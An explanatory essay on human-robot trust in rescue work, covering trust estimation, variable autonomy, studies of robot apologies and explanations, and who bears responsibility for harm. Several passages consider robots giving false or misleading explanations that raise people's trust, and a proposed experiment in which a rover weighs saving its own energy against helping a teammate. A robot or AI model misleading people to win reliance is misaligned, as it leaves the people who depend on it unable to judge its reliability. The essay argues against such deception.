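Suppose a team plans to use the drone to search a street after an explosion. Before the mission, team members report how far they trust it and learn how it makes decisions and where it may fail. They also agree on a "concept of operations", a plan for what the drone may do, when it must signal uncertainty and when control passes between the drone and its pilot. Under their plan, the drone may fly itself over empty ground, but the pilot must take over if its navigation becomes erratic within 50 metres of people.

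During the mission, each robot would keep estimates of how far it should trust its teammates and how far they trust it. It would infer their trust from their behaviour, such as how often they override it, how closely they watch it and how many tasks they give it. A Bayesian belief network, which updates linked probabilities as evidence arrives, would combine these signs.

Smoke now disturbs the drone's navigation, and it drifts towards a crowd. The pilot corrects it twice, so the drone lowers its estimate of her trust. The drone could explain that smoke is the problem, which might repair her trust but would not stop the drift. It could also warn teammates who have not noticed the problem. Webb and Hunt call this trust dampening, which means deliberately lowering trust that has become too high. Because people are nearby, the pilot takes control under the agreed rule.

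Afterwards, the team compares the drone's estimates with what people say they thought of it. The team also simulates other courses of action, such as an earlier handover, to see whether they would have worked better.

A rule triggered only by low trust would be dangerous here. If the pilot trusted the drone too much, she would not correct it, and its estimate of her trust would stay high while it drifted. The rule should therefore also respond to the navigation error. A handover helps only if the pilot can fly the drone. If she is busy or smoke blocks its camera, she needs another option, such as landing it on ground the team has already cleared.

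Most of the framework is still a proposal. Hunt and colleagues described an experiment in which a rover would choose between helping its human teammate and saving its own energy, but they had not run it. The Bristol gas search tested one possible input to the framework and found that changes in people's trust correlated with how closely their movements matched those of the robot they used most. Webb and Hunt say the evidence for such measures needs strengthening, and they report no trial of the complete loop. Variable autonomy itself is more established, and nuclear operators already share control of a robot arm this way without a computer estimating their trust.

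### Do apologies and explanations work?

Researchers have tested trust repair after a failure more than any other part of the framework. According to *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), apologies may work by encouraging forgiveness, explanations by providing information, and denials by misinforming people.

Esterwood and Robert (2022), in *A Literature Review of Trust Repair in HRI*, found 22 studies of robots, with mixed results:

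| Message | Studies in which it repaired trust | Studies in which it did not | Studies in which it damaged trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Explanation | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Denial | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Promise | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The table omits studies that found the effect depended on something else, such as timing. One study found that explanations worked less well after more severe failures. Counting studies in this way can also be misleading, because a small study can easily miss a real effect.

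The same researchers later pooled 22 studies, with 3,763 participants, that compared trust repair with no repair. Hindi (2025), in *Study finds robots struggle to repair broken human trust*, reports that apologies and explanations worked best, but that Esterwood called the overall effect "so small that it's not practically meaningful". The strong recovery after an explained refusal in the Bristol game may therefore be unusual, or particular to that situation.

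Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025) found a larger apparent effect in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics and Trust Repair*, but their robot apologised to everyone, so the study cannot show how much trust would have recovered without an apology. Thirty people worked with a four-legged robot that fetched foam bricks in one task and counted them in another. After a failure, it displayed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Trust fell by 19.5 points out of 100 in the fetching task and by 20.1 in the counting task, then recovered by 44% and 38% of those amounts after the apology.

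Repeated failures make trust harder to repair, and in Esterwood and Robert's experiment three failures were enough to prevent a full recovery. Esterwood told the University of Michigan that a robot should master a new task before it tries to repair trust, or it may lose that trust for good.

Promises are especially risky. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, cite one study in which a promise to improve raised trust more than an explanation did. In another study they cite, a robot that made a promise and then failed again lost more trust than if it had said nothing. A commander who knows that a fault will recur should not let the robot promise that it won't.

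*WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) cites evidence that denials sometimes do less for trust than no repair at all, and in *Would You Trust Me Now?* (2025) denials caused more discomfort than an apology or compensation. The 2025 study also found that people with a strong general tendency to trust were more receptive to apologies, so apologies may be least effective with the people most likely to distrust a robot they have to use.

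The evidence conflicts on when a robot should try to repair trust. Esterwood and Robert conclude that apologies and promises work better soon after a violation. But *Timing Is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2015), which they cite, describes an evacuation simulation in which apologies and promises failed immediately after the robot's mistake and worked when it next asked people to follow it. A message may have more influence when people are about to make a decision, so someone who has to use the robot anyway may benefit most from an explanation just before she decides how closely to check it.

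### Should a robot win back people who cannot refuse it?

Repairing trust can put a person at greater risk when she cannot refuse to work with a robot. She can often still protect herself by checking its work, keeping her distance or staying ready to override it. If an apology persuades her to stop, she loses that protection even though the robot is no more reliable. In the earlier example of a robot searching 12 rooms, an apology that persuaded the firefighter not to recheck six of them would double the expected number of errors.

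People can trust a robot more for reasons unrelated to how well it works. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, had 80 students search for coded cubes outdoors with a robotic dog. In some groups the dog followed the student, danced when she found a useful cube and hung its head when she did not. Students rated an attentive dog that searched badly about as trustworthy as one that searched well, even though the ratings concerned its ability to do the task. When the dog was inattentive, poor searching lowered trust substantially.

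In the study by Naderi and colleagues, the apology mainly made the robot seem friendlier, but ratings of its competence also partly recovered, even though the robot had done nothing between the two ratings except apologise.

One reply is that distrust can also make the work less safe. On this view, trust repair is acceptable if it gives people accurate information, because their trust then changes for a good reason. If a robot explains that dust blocked its sensor in one corridor, a teammate can rely on it elsewhere and check it carefully when the dust returns. The battery experiment partly supports this view, since accurate feedback helped when people expected failures.

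People's trust may not depend much on how informative a robot's message about its failure is. Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people solve six puzzles with a robot that failed during three of them. After a failure, the robot either carried on as though nothing had happened, said that something might have gone wrong and asked the person to fix it, or correctly named its mistake. When it named a misplaced piece or a failed pickup, it also corrected the mistake. Both kinds of acknowledgement, even the vague one, raised trust compared with none. They did not differ significantly from each other, though the study could have missed a modest difference. When the robot had merely frozen for 15 seconds, neither message made a significant difference.

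These participants could at least see the misplaced piece. A firefighter may be unable to see what her robot is doing, so a false explanation could persuade her as easily as a true one. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) includes a scripted message that attributes a failed delivery to a smudged camera and adds that a staff member has cleaned the lens. Such a message gives her a good reason to rely on the robot again if someone has cleaned the lens, but otherwise it is more dangerous than a simple apology because the added detail sounds like evidence.

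The reply therefore works only if designers make sure explanations are true and, where possible, let people check them. A photograph from the clean camera or a successful test run would be better than a sentence. Researchers could also give the same explanation to people working with a repaired robot and to people whose robot is still faulty. A good explanation would increase reliance only on the repaired robot, whereas most current studies count any rise in trust as a success.

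Designers have a stronger duty to be honest with people who cannot refuse to use a robot. A customer who discovers that a robot's excuses are false can stop using it, which gives its maker some reason not to deceive her. A soldier or employee who has to use it can't put that pressure on the maker. She also needs the truth more, because adjusting her precautions may be the only choice she has left. Designers should therefore have the robot lower her trust when it is about to attempt something it does badly, even if this makes her less willing to cooperate.

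### Reducing the need for the robot

A backup gives people another option when the robot fails. If two robots each have a 0.4 chance of shutting a valve and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6², or 0.64. But in the Bristol gas search, both robots went silent at the same time. A second robot with the same radio adds little protection against a radio fault, so a cable or a hand tool may be a better backup.

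Backups cost money and take up space, and a human backup may have to wait somewhere dangerous. A colleague standing by at the valve also cannot search for casualties. In the worked example, her presence is worth 23 points to the trapped firefighter, but a commander would have to subtract whatever she could have achieved elsewhere.

Training can improve people's alternatives to relying on a robot, without extra equipment. Webb and Hunt recommend teaching team members where a robot is likely to fail, though they leave open how long before a mission this should happen. Crews could also practise with a robot that stops answering or reports that a room containing gas is clear. They would learn to recognise these failures and to finish the job or get out without the robot.

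Such training takes time, and if a robot fails in half of all exercises but in only one mission in fifty, crews may learn to distrust it too much. Instructors would have to tell them that the exercises exaggerate the failure rate. Webb and Hunt cite an experiment by Pataranutaporn and colleagues in which what people were told about a chatbot beforehand changed how trustworthy and effective they thought it was. A briefing can therefore create overtrust as well as prevent it.

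A right to refuse would help a grid operator whose employer requires them to use a recommender, but not the trapped firefighter, who would still have no better option than the robot.

The right to work without a robot would mean little if people suffered for using that right. Lionel Robert told the University of Michigan's School of Information that workers may try to bypass a robot they distrust, which could reduce their performance. They could then lose their jobs for poor performance or for failing to comply. An employer who offers a real choice would therefore have to allow more time for work without the robot and not count the delay against the worker.

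Refusals can also cause harm. In the earlier example of crews searching for gas leaks, the freedom to refuse reduced the share of missed leaks only if the robot was worse than the crews. A rescuer's refusal may leave a casualty, who has no say in the decision, waiting longer.

A limited right of refusal might preserve much of the benefit. Crews could refuse a robot that had failed a test before departure or had an unresolved fault, and a commander who overruled them would have to record why. The records would also show which robots crews refused most often, which a commander might never learn if crews had to use every robot without complaint.

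### Who answers for harm when someone required the use?

Webb and Hunt want the concept of operations to state what users, commanders, technicians and manufacturers are each responsible for. It would also state how far human team members answer morally and legally for the robot's actions. After an accident, investigators could use it to work out whether the equipment failed, someone stepped outside their role or the plan was at fault.

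A plan cannot settle who is responsible simply by naming someone. If it makes a pilot responsible for a drone she has no way to stop, she can be blamed for harm she could not prevent. Responsibility should depend on what each person knew and could have done differently.

Suppose the drone injures a bystander. If the pilot had a clear warning, a working override and enough time, and did nothing, she bears much of the responsibility. If she had reported the drift and her commander ordered her to fly anyway, the commander bears more of it. If the manufacturer concealed a known fault, the pilot and commander were both working from false information. One person's share of the responsibility does not necessarily reduce another's. Legal liability is a separate matter, since different rules can apply to military orders, employment and defective products.

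The commander may also have been right to order the flight despite the known fault, if the drone was the best chance of finding someone alive. Even so, the commander should be able to explain what the alternatives were and why they were worse, and the organisation may owe the injured bystander compensation. Requiring the pilot to use the drone also created a duty to tell her about the fault and give her whatever protection was practical.

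Variable autonomy makes it easy to blame the wrong person. If a drone hands control to its pilot two seconds before it hits someone, the log will show that she was flying it. Receiving control should make her responsible only if she had the time and information to use it. A useful log would record when the drone first detected the problem, what it showed her, and who was in control at impact. It should also include the order to fly and any objection she made.
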